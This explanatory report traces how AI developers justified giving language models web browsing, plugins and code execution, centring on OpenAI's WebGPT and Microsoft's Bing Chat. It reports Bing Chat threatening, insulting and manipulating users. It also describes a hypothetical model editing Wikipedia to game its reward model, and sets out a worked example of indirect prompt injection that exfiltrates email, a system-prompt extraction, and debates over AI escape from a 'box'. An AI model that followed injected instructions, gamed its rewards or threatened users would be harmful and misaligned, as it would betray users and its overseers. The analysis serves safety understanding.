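# How frontier developers justified giving language models browsing, plugins and code execution, 2021–2024

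## What does it mean to give a language model tools, and why did it need justifying?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, or short piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Without other software, a model cannot look anything up, send a message or change a file. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced a way to connect ChatGPT to outside services, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". That text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

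A tool is any external function that a language model can call, such as a web search, a company's booking service or a program that executes code. The main launches began with OpenAI's WebGPT, a research prototype that browsed the web, in December 2021. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, which included a browser and a code interpreter, that March. In June, OpenAI added function calling, which let developers connect models to their own software. Later that year, Google and Microsoft launched assistants that worked with users' own email and files. Anthropic launched computer use, in which a model operates a desktop computer, in October 2024.

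Developers wanted tools because a model's training data goes out of date and models tend to invent facts. OpenAI argued that plugins could supply fresh information and references for users to check. But tools also removed a safeguard that had existed by default. When a model only wrote text, a person had to read it, believe it and act on it before it could do much damage. Once software acts on the text directly, a person may see the result only afterwards, or never.

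### How text becomes action

OpenAI and Anthropic's current developer guides describe essentially the same tool-use loop, which a question about the weather in Paris can illustrate.

1. The developer of an application writes a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. Software places these descriptions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds.
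2. The user asks about the weather in Paris. Instead of an answer, the model writes a structured request that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. Ordinary software reads the request and runs the matching function.
4. The software adds the result, say 25 degrees, to the conversation as more text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or another request, in which case the loop goes round again.

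According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, tool descriptions go into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions. They take up space like any other text. The model receives a tool's description and output, but never its code.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model's requests go to the application developer's code or to Anthropic's servers, which can run or refuse them. Anthropic's servers handle every step of web search and code execution, and may run several searches before the application receives a reply. The developer's code usually runs tools such as one that updates a customer database.

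A model has to learn the format of these requests. To teach a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same text-based browser, because a model trained only on ordinary language would not know the valid commands. These included searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. If the model wrote anything else, the software counted it as an invalid action and otherwise ignored it, so the model could act only through the valid commands.

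Some tools retrieve information, while others have side effects, which are changes in the world such as a sent email or an edited page. The two kinds overlap, because opening a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and the address in that request can carry information out. OpenAI acknowledged when it presented WebGPT that following existing links "can have side-effects".

### A summary that sends an email

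Suppose an assistant has two tools, one that fetches web pages and one that sends email from the user's account. The user asks for a summary of a web page. The model writes a request for the page, and the software fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation.

The page's author has added a passage that human visitors cannot see, instructing AI systems to email details of the conversation to an outside address. The model receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the page, including the hidden passage, as one continuous text. If it treats the passage as an instruction, it outputs a request to the email tool, and the software runs the request because it is correctly formed. The user gets a summary and may never learn about the email.

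Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect if the text sits in a page, file or message that the model reads, as it does here. OpenAI's public explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, likens the technique to phishing, with the AI system as the target of the deception. Fortune (2025) described the same danger in AI-powered browsers, where hidden commands on a page could lead the software to share a user's emails.

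Prompt injection is possible because language models process instructions and data together as text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters data that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately. They can't do this with a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what a system can do after a successful attack.

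Training a model to ignore such passages helps, but only up to a point. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent (a system that uses tools over many steps towards a goal) that carries out tasks in a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test on 31 injection scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with only warnings in the prompt and 23% with the final version of the model. OpenAI had picked scenarios that had defeated earlier versions at some point, so these figures are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, but they do show why developers also needed safeguards outside the model.

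### Where a developer can intervene

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides an attack into a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the web page is the source and the email tool is the sink. A developer can break the connection between them at several points.

**Which tools exist.** If the model had no email tool, the hidden passage might still spoil the summary, but the model could not send an email. OpenAI applied this reasoning to its ChatGPT browsing plugin, which could make only GET requests, the type normally used to fetch a page, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that the restriction reduced certain risks without eliminating them.

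**Which requests are allowed.** The software sees each request before running it and can apply fixed rules. For example, it might accept only email addresses that the user has already approved. David C recommends a stricter principle, taken from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it is processing that party's text. An assistant could not then use the email tool while reading a stranger's web page. The usual restriction for model-written code is a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The code can calculate and produce files there, but it cannot contact the internet.

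The assistant could show the user the draft email and wait for approval before sending it. A user who had asked for a summary would probably refuse. This safeguard works only if the assistant asks and the user reads the request. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask before actions such as making purchases and sending emails. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. A software rule that held back every outgoing email until the user approved it would not depend on the model's judgement, but it would interrupt the user more often.

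A developer can restrict a feature to people from a waitlist or to paying customers, or cap the number of turns in a conversation. These limits would not stop the email in the example, but fewer people would be exposed to such an attack, and the developer could watch a smaller number of cases more closely.

A technical limit restricts what a tool can do. Examples include read-only browsing, a blocked network connection and a confirmation step that the software enforces. An access limit restricts who may use a feature, or how much. Developers often announced both in the same post, but the two protect people differently. Halving the number of users should roughly halve the number of accidents, but each remaining user still runs the same risk. A company can also lift an access limit without having made the product any safer.

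Technical limits make a product less useful. When OpenAI cut its code interpreter off from the internet in 2023, it acknowledged the lost functionality and called the choice "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" left room for a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a later product whose tool for running code had limited network access.

### The kinds of risk

OpenAI sorted the dangers of Operator by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned", in the sense of wanting or doing something harmful. The same division works for the earlier launches, with the addition that even a system that only searches and answers can mislead the person who asked.

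False answers were the most familiar problem. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but they warned that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because they included citations. People tend to trust automated systems too much, so a better-sourced system could lead users to check its answers less, and its remaining errors would then do more harm. Sandboxes and confirmation steps don't prevent this, because a false answer can do harm without the model taking any action.

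Asking users to confirm each action does not prevent deliberate misuse, because the user wants the harm. Before launching plugins, OpenAI used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Its testers found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent and spam emails, and a spammer would approve every message. The developer has to rely on the model refusing, on monitoring accounts, or on denying some people access. OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of tasks in an internal test of harmful requests specific to agents, such as buying illicit goods, but cautioned that test scores do not guarantee the same performance in real use.

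In attacks through content, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in the summary example. Adding a confirmation step or removing the email tool can help. Vetting users does little, because the attacker doesn't need an account, only a page or message that the assistant will read.

The last kind is unintended action by the model, with no attacker involved. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 requests resembling everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

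OpenAI published those figures in a system card, a developer's account of a model's or product's risks, tests and safeguards. They date from 2025, after the launches listed above, and come from OpenAI's own tests. A 13% error rate on errands is also weak evidence about rarer and worse failures, for which 100 requests is a small sample.

### Why web access had seemed a serious step

Writers on AI risk had discussed connections to the outside world long before chatbots could browse. Much of that discussion was about confining a powerful system to an isolated computer with narrow channels for input and output. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and considered even this design difficult to control. One reason is that a system far more intelligent than its keepers might use its answers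 to persuade them to do what it could not do directly. An internet connection would give it many more ways to act on the world.

Tegmark (2023), a physicist and campaigner on AI risk, summarised the conventional wisdom on what not to do with powerful AI in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Developers should not teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public interface that other people's programs could use, or start an arms race. Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all of these rules.

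The list was meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster than humans can follow. GPT-3 was nowhere near capable of that, so someone could accept every item and still think it harmless to let such a model run searches. It was harder to say how capable a model had to become before the rule applied, and who had to show that it was still below that point. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT's own browsing to be very low, but conceded that the burden of proving web access safe should grow as models became more capable, even for access during training.

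## What did OpenAI say about the risks of web access when it built WebGPT in 2021?

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could look things up before answering a question. OpenAI built it for research, not as a product. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task, and connected it to a simple text-based browser.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped lead the project, described two aims for it on the podcast TalkRL. The first was truthfulness, since GPT-3 often produced plausible nonsense and citations would let people check what it wrote. The second was to find out whether a language model could become a kind of agent. The web has a lot of writing but few records of people working through a task step by step, so it wasn't clear that a model trained on it could work that way. OpenAI had tried to build web-using agents years before, in a project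 called World of Bits, but they worked from images of the screen and did badly. GPT-3 made it practical to try again with text.

OpenAI's researchers counted WebGPT as safety work. Jacob Hilton, who helped lead the project, listed it in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) as part of the company's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some outside critics thought building agents that use the web would make AI more dangerous.

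### How WebGPT answered a question

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with a question about how to train the local crows to bring gifts. At each step, the software gave the model a written summary of the question, the passages quoted so far, the past actions and the text of the current page, and the model replied with a single command. In the example, the model had already searched Microsoft's Bing, clicked on a birdwatcher's page about gifts from crows, quoted a passage from it and returned to the search results. It had 96 of its 100 permitted actions left.

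The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond the summary. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, or when it reached the limit on actions or on quoted text. If the model had collected at least one passage, the software then showed it the question and the passages, and the model wrote an answer with references.

The software also removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question. These filters stopped the model from copying existing answers. The main protection for the outside world was the short list of commands, none of which let the model type into a page.

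### Training on human judgements

The model learned to use the browser from the 6,000 human demonstrations. Imitation alone was unlikely to make it much better than the people it imitated, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. They used most of these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, people are predicted to prefer A about 73% of the time.

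Contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, so they did not have to research the facts themselves. Schulman said the questions covered science, history and current events, and that contractors could hardly have judged the answers without citations. But this method also rewards answers for having references that look convincing. Nakano and colleagues warned that it encouraged models to cherry-pick references, and they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

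The researchers tried two ways of using the scores. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and error, making whatever it did before a high score more likely in future. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, but has it make several complete attempts at a question and keeps the answer with the highest score. Compared with a single answer from the imitation-trained model, contractors preferred the best of 64 attempts 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answer 58% of the time. Combining the methods added little, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the models they used for their main results.

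### How good were the answers?

The main test used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The model and the demonstrators had used the same browser and supplied references, which made the comparison reasonably fair.

The model also beat the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed marking criteria. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this result because the contractors found it harder to check facts without references, and because many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort answers.

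WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch people who believe common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited a source. It could find a source for almost any claim. With one standard prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

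### Why OpenAI called the risk very low

Nakano and colleagues discussed live web access in a short section of the paper (6.5). They first warned that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer.

The model could learn to make such an edit without any wish to deceive, because the reward model scored an answer and its references without considering how the references came to exist. A claim backed by Wikipedia would look well supported, so the answer would probably score highly, and reinforcement learning would make the edit more likely next time. The model would only have to make the edit by chance during training, without a human demonstrating it.

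Nakano and colleagues nevertheless judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low. Their argument had two parts:

- The model could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following links that already existed. Editing Wikipedia was not directly available to it.
- A sufficiently capable system might find a way to gain further powers from that starting point, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so.

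The first part is mostly sound, but following a link is not always harmless. In a forum discussion of WebGPT, one commenter pointed out that under web standards, requesting a page should change nothing, but many sites ignore this. On some sites, following a link can log a user out or delete a file. WebGPT could not fill in a login form, which ruled out many of the worst cases.

The second part was a judgement that OpenAI based on "our experience with GPT-3". Section 6.5 describes no experiment in which the researchers gave the model a chance to misuse its access. The sources for the longer-term danger were also speculative. The paper cites *Crystal Society*, a science fiction novel by Max Harms, for the idea that a system might escalate its privileges, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the more serious risks from stronger models. Still, the judgement was reasonable, because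 GPT-3 had trouble telling a good source from a bad one, and even the critics accepted that it was not dangerous.

The Wikipedia example depends on reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained some versions of WebGPT that way, with the same live access, but the best model used rejection sampling instead. Rejection sampling would not have taught the model a bad habit, though it multiplied the number of actions. With 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each, a single question could lead to 6,400 actions on the live web, and discarding an attempt would not have undone its side effects.

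Section 6.5 is concerned with what a model might do to other people's websites, and does not mention prompt injection.

### The standard for stronger models

Nakano and colleagues did not expect their argument to hold indefinitely. They wanted the burden of proof to rise with capability, so a developer would need better evidence for a stronger model and could not rely on a weaker one having caused no trouble.

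OpenAI applied this "even at train time". WebGPT used the live web throughout its training, before anyone could know how the finished model would behave. In the Wikipedia example, the damage happens during training, so a review just before launch would come too late to prevent it.

The paper also suggests catching exploitative behaviour early with "tripwire tests", in which the developer sets up an opportunity to misbehave and watches whether the model takes it. For a browsing model, this might be a dummy encyclopedia page with a working edit button. If the model edited the page to support its answer, the researchers would discover the problem before it affected a real site. Nakano and colleagues did not describe a particular test, and they did not say how much proof a given level of capability would require or who should assess it. It is therefore hard to say exactly when a developer has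 fallen short of the standard, although the standard does give some basis for judging OpenAI's later launches.

In the announcement, OpenAI said that the risks would grow as models became more capable and that "we are working on establishing internal safeguards against them". It did not say what those safeguards were. The gap was small for a prototype with no public users, but OpenAI had still given a model live web access before finishing the safeguards it expected stronger models to need.

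### Other models that searched

WebGPT was not the first language model to use a search engine. About six months earlier, Facebook's AI researchers had published BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that looked up current information on subjects such as films and television. VentureBeat described Google's LaMDA, a conversational model that checked its own statements by searching for sources, and a DeepMind system that used Google Search to answer questions. The DeepMind system took the first 20 search results, picked the 50 most promising paragraphs, wrote four candidate answers from each and chose the best of the 200. DeepMind's GopherCite, which followed in March 2022, supported its answers with quotations from pages it found through Google.

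These systems gave their models different amounts of control. In BlenderBot 2.0, one component wrote a search query from the conversation, and the software returned a set number of documents. WebGPT chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so it could follow a link, give up on a page or start a new search. This control made WebGPT more useful for difficult questions. It also made WebGPT the most like an agent of these systems, which probably explains why it drew more criticism from people worried about AI risk.

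VentureBeat's own concerns were about information: the live web is less carefully filtered than training datasets, people can manipulate search rankings, and a model may pick sources because users will find them convincing. A list of permitted commands doesn't address these problems. OpenAI later cited WebGPT, BlenderBot 2.0, GopherCite and LaMDA as precedents for its ChatGPT browsing plugin.

### Had OpenAI let a model "out of the box"?

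Soon after the announcement, a user of LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, asked whether OpenAI had just done what people there had long warned against. Forum members used "boxing" to mean confining an AI to an isolated computer, and their usual example of letting one out was giving it internet access. One commenter replied that OpenAI had no powerful AI to box. Another was more pessimistic, concluding that the organisations likely to build a powerful AI were evidently not going to box it.

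Hilton addressed the concern in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post that explained some of the motivation for WebGPT. Hilton argued that the more capable an AI system is, the less access it needs to do harm. Restrictions therefore have to be severe to make much difference, and severe restrictions greatly hinder research, which Hilton thought hard to justify. Hilton favoured carefully assessing the risks before each project, with monitoring. Doing the work early would also reveal problems while the stakes were low and give organisations practice in handling them.

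Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not persuaded. In a 2022 discussion, Habryka agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky in itself, but called reinforcement learning on the live web about the worst direction the field could take. Habryka argued that it would reward models for acting as agents where their actions had permanent effects, and that other developers would copy it. Habryka saw value in finding risky behaviour early, but thought such work needed strong safeguards and a clear message that it should soon stop. To the objection about cost, Habryka replied that boxing is inherently expensive, that OpenAI should set an example by paying for it, and that partial restrictions could also help, for example by making it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people.

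Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, defended the project. He was not a neutral party, since Nakano and colleagues credit him and Beth Barnes with suggesting it. Christiano argued that an AI system clever enough to be dangerous with web access would probably be dangerous without it, because its developers would have to give it more important powers to make it useful. He thought the risk came mainly from making models more intelligent. In his view, a less intelligent model with more tools would be safer than a more intelligent, isolated model that does the same work, and people who trusted the isolation might build something that would be catastrophic if the isolation failed.

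On this view, it would be valuable to see a successor to WebGPT cheat its reward model, because researchers would learn from the failure with almost no harm done. Christiano also disputed the description of the training, saying that the rewards came from human judgements of answers and browsing, not from long-term effects on the internet that nobody could follow. Christiano conceded that WebGPT was an impressive demonstration and might draw more people into building such systems. He could imagine this making publication harmful on balance, but did not believe that it had.

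Both sides were mostly arguing about future systems. Christiano's point is somewhat convincing for those, because a ban on browsing would be poor protection against a system that could get around it. It is less convincing for the weaker models that developers would release over the next few years. The Wikipedia example involves a model that takes a harmful action by mistake, and leaving forms out of the browser prevents that. This restriction took little away from WebGPT, which still outperformed its human demonstrators. Hilton's claim that only heavy restrictions bring a meaningful benefit doesn't fit this case, although it may fit a much more capable model.

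Hilton suggested caution in one area, calling training models on tasks that require real-world side effects a "bright line" that developers should think carefully before crossing. The assistant Hilton hoped to see within a few years would handle any reasonable text-based task that did not require such side effects. By January 2025 OpenAI was offering Operator, which could perform tasks with real-world side effects, such as placing orders and sending emails.

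## What had Microsoft tested before it launched Bing Chat, and what went wrong?

On 7 February 2023, fourteen months after OpenAI presented WebGPT, Microsoft opened a public preview of "the new Bing". It included Bing Chat, a chatbot that searched the web and summarised what it found. Users needed a Microsoft account and had to join a waitlist. Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, a far stronger model than the GPT-3 behind WebGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, and Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

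The WebGPT researchers had wanted better evidence of safety for stronger models. Microsoft described much more testing for Bing Chat than OpenAI had for WebGPT, but within days of its launch Bing Chat was insulting and threatening some of its users.

### How Bing Chat worked

When a user sent a message, software gave the model that message along with the recent conversation, the top search results and standing instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work on the product, says the search results were there to "ground" the reply in high-ranking web pages. The reply included links to those pages so users could check it.

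The metaprompt soon leaked. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained it through a direct prompt injection, claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking the chatbot to print its instructions. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, noted that the text was probably genuine because other people had extracted almost the same text in different ways.

According to the leaked text, the model could run up to three searches per turn, and its "action is limited to the chat box". It was not supposed to suggest tasks such as booking a flight, presumably because it could not carry them out. Bing Chat's tools were therefore about as limited as WebGPT's. The main differences were its stronger model and larger audience.

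Some of those people asked for Bing Chat to book flights and send email, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of the preview. Microsoft was collecting such ideas for possible use in later releases.

### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft began examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022. Staff from both Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model with no added safeguards. A team of experts from several disciplines then ran many rounds of red-teaming on the Bing product before the preview opened. Other testers looked for weaknesses while using the new features without trying to break them.

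Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen among millions of conversations. To estimate that, Microsoft built a partly automated test, which it explained using the example of harmful content:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular type of harmful content.
2. A second chatbot played the part of a user and followed the templates in conversations with Bing.
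3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, using guidelines adapted from those for human linguists. Microsoft refined the guidelines until the model and the humans largely agreed.
4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft could repeat the test whenever it changed the product, but the test could only measure harms for which someone had thought to write a template. The document gives three examples of what Microsoft measured: harmful content, answers unsupported by the sources, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Starting an argument with a user does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

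It is also unclear how much of this testing took place before the launch, because Microsoft last revised the document in April 2023 and describes the simulated conversations as part of an "updated" system.

Bing Chat used classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to check searches, messages and replies for harmful content. If they flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. The waitlist limited the number of users while Microsoft learned how people used and misused the chatbot.

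Microsoft's document does not mention the risk that a web page might contain instructions for the model. It treats pages as a remedy for invented facts and advises users to check them. Yet Bing Chat put text from the top search results into the same input as Microsoft's instructions, which left it open to indirect prompt injection. By October 2023, after researchers had demonstrated such attacks on Bing, a Microsoft paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit included text from third parties in its definition of prompt injection.

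### The Sydney conversations

Microsoft's launch demonstration contained errors. Dmitri Brereton checked it and found that Bing had made up many of the figures in a financial comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. For example, it gave Lululemon's earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. Microsoft's safety document later listed company earnings among the subjects on which the chatbot was more likely to go beyond its sources.

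Bing Chat behaved more strangely as people came off the waitlist. One Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film would not come out until 16 December 2022, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user objected, it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It later accused the user of wasting its time and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Finally, it offered a button for the user to admit being wrong and apologise.

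Another Reddit user asked whether Bing Chat remembered their previous conversation. It claimed that it did, but produced only an empty box. When the user pointed this out, the chatbot said it had lost some of its memories, then said it felt sad and scared. The user explained that Microsoft had designed it to forget each session, and it asked a string of questions, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison cautioned that the model was only predicting text, not having an existential crisis, and had evidently learned from a lot of science fiction. He was fairly confident that both sets of screenshots were real, because they resembled other reports.

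In the third case, von Hagen asked Bing Chat for its honest opinion of him. It searched for his name, mentioned his recent posts about the leaked instructions and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, although it added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." It also threatened to report him to the authorities, which it had no means of doing. The search probably contributed to this reply by giving the model an account of a dispute between the chatbot and von Hagen, which the model then continued.

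The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot said its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for it. It told Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him, and claimed that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

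Bing Chat could only search and write, so it could not act on any of these threats or wishes, but that restriction did not protect the people who read them.

### Why Microsoft capped the number of turns

In its post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. The company thought this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied users' tone. Microsoft added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most users would never see it.

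Both explanations fit how the product worked. The software included the recent conversation in each new request, so a hostile exchange became part of the text the model had to continue. One angry reply made another more likely, and clearing the conversation would break the pattern.

In a second post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the earlier text did not carry over. Microsoft could introduce the caps quickly, without retraining the model. It expected them to inconvenience few people, because most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft said it would explore raising the caps, and soon began raising them.

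A cap on turns is normally an access limit, but this one was also partly a technical limit because it changed the text the model received.

The published conversations only partly support Microsoft's explanation. The *Avatar* argument ran to at least a dozen messages from the user. The accusation of time-wasting came after the fifth, so the cap would have prevented it, but not the mistake about the date, which came near the beginning. The conversation about memory, as posted, was exactly five turns long. Von Hagen's question was apparently the first message of its session, because the reply began "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked instructions allowed that introduction only at the start of a conversation. The screenshots may omit earlier messages, but as posted, two of these three conversations could have happened under the new cap.

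The cap also did little to prevent false answers or exposure to hidden instructions in web pages, since a single search could lead to either. Microsoft seems to have restricted what the chatbot would discuss as well. Mollman found that when users asked about its feelings or Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

### Was Microsoft surprised?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft made a narrower claim in its first-week post, saying it "didn't fully envision" that people would use the chat for general discovery of the world and for social entertainment.

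That is a little hard to believe, since the leaked instructions told the model to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". They also covered users who tried to manipulate it by pretending to test it or by acting. Microsoft had evidently expected people to play with the chatbot, even if it underestimated for how long.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, went further, writing on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta talked of reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."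 Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled what users saw in February.

Semafor quoted another forum user, who thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative was not sure what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. Microsoft responded that it had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020, and that what it learned had "helped to inform" the new Bing. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

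Semafor's reporter forgave executives for not reading a few easily missed forum posts, but was less forgiving of their apparent failure to expect trouble, since chatbots were known to go wrong when people provoked them. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, its Twitter chatbot, within 24 hours after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Even if Scott is right that a laboratory could not have revealed Sydney's behaviour, users had already reported the problem when Microsoft tested Sydney outside the laboratory.

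TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year to slow down, because an inadequately trained version of OpenAI's technology might give strange responses. A Microsoft spokesperson told TheWrap that the company does not comment on "rumors or speculation".

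The warning is consistent with a theory Willison proposed in February. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, much as it had trained WebGPT, and Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. He was guessing from the leaked metaprompt, and Microsoft's safety document does not describe how the company trained the model to behave.

Competition may have influenced both Microsoft's rush to launch and OpenAI's warnings. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* reports that Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. OpenAI, in turn, stood to gain from a slower Bing rollout, but its reported prediction was accurate.

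### The safety board and the Indian test

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a formal procedure for deciding whether a model was ready. In its paper for the UK summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. The paper lists GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint process.

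Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less reassuring account in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop the wider release.

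Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later abandoned the first part of that denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the New Yorker published in April 2026. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has confirmed that the tests used GPT-4.

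Some people at OpenAI evidently knew about the plan, but Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test only informally, after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it there. Jacob Hilton, who had helped lead WebGPT, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had tested older models in India under the same codename. Kokotajlo's claim about the reports of strange behaviour matters more. If the safety board received them before February 2023, the people responsible for reviewing the model knew of the problem when Microsoft launched Bing Chat. But Kokotajlo was repeating what others had said, and Microsoft disputed the account.

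The safety board came up again in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit Elon Musk had filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI company. He accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified about another case involving the board's review. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

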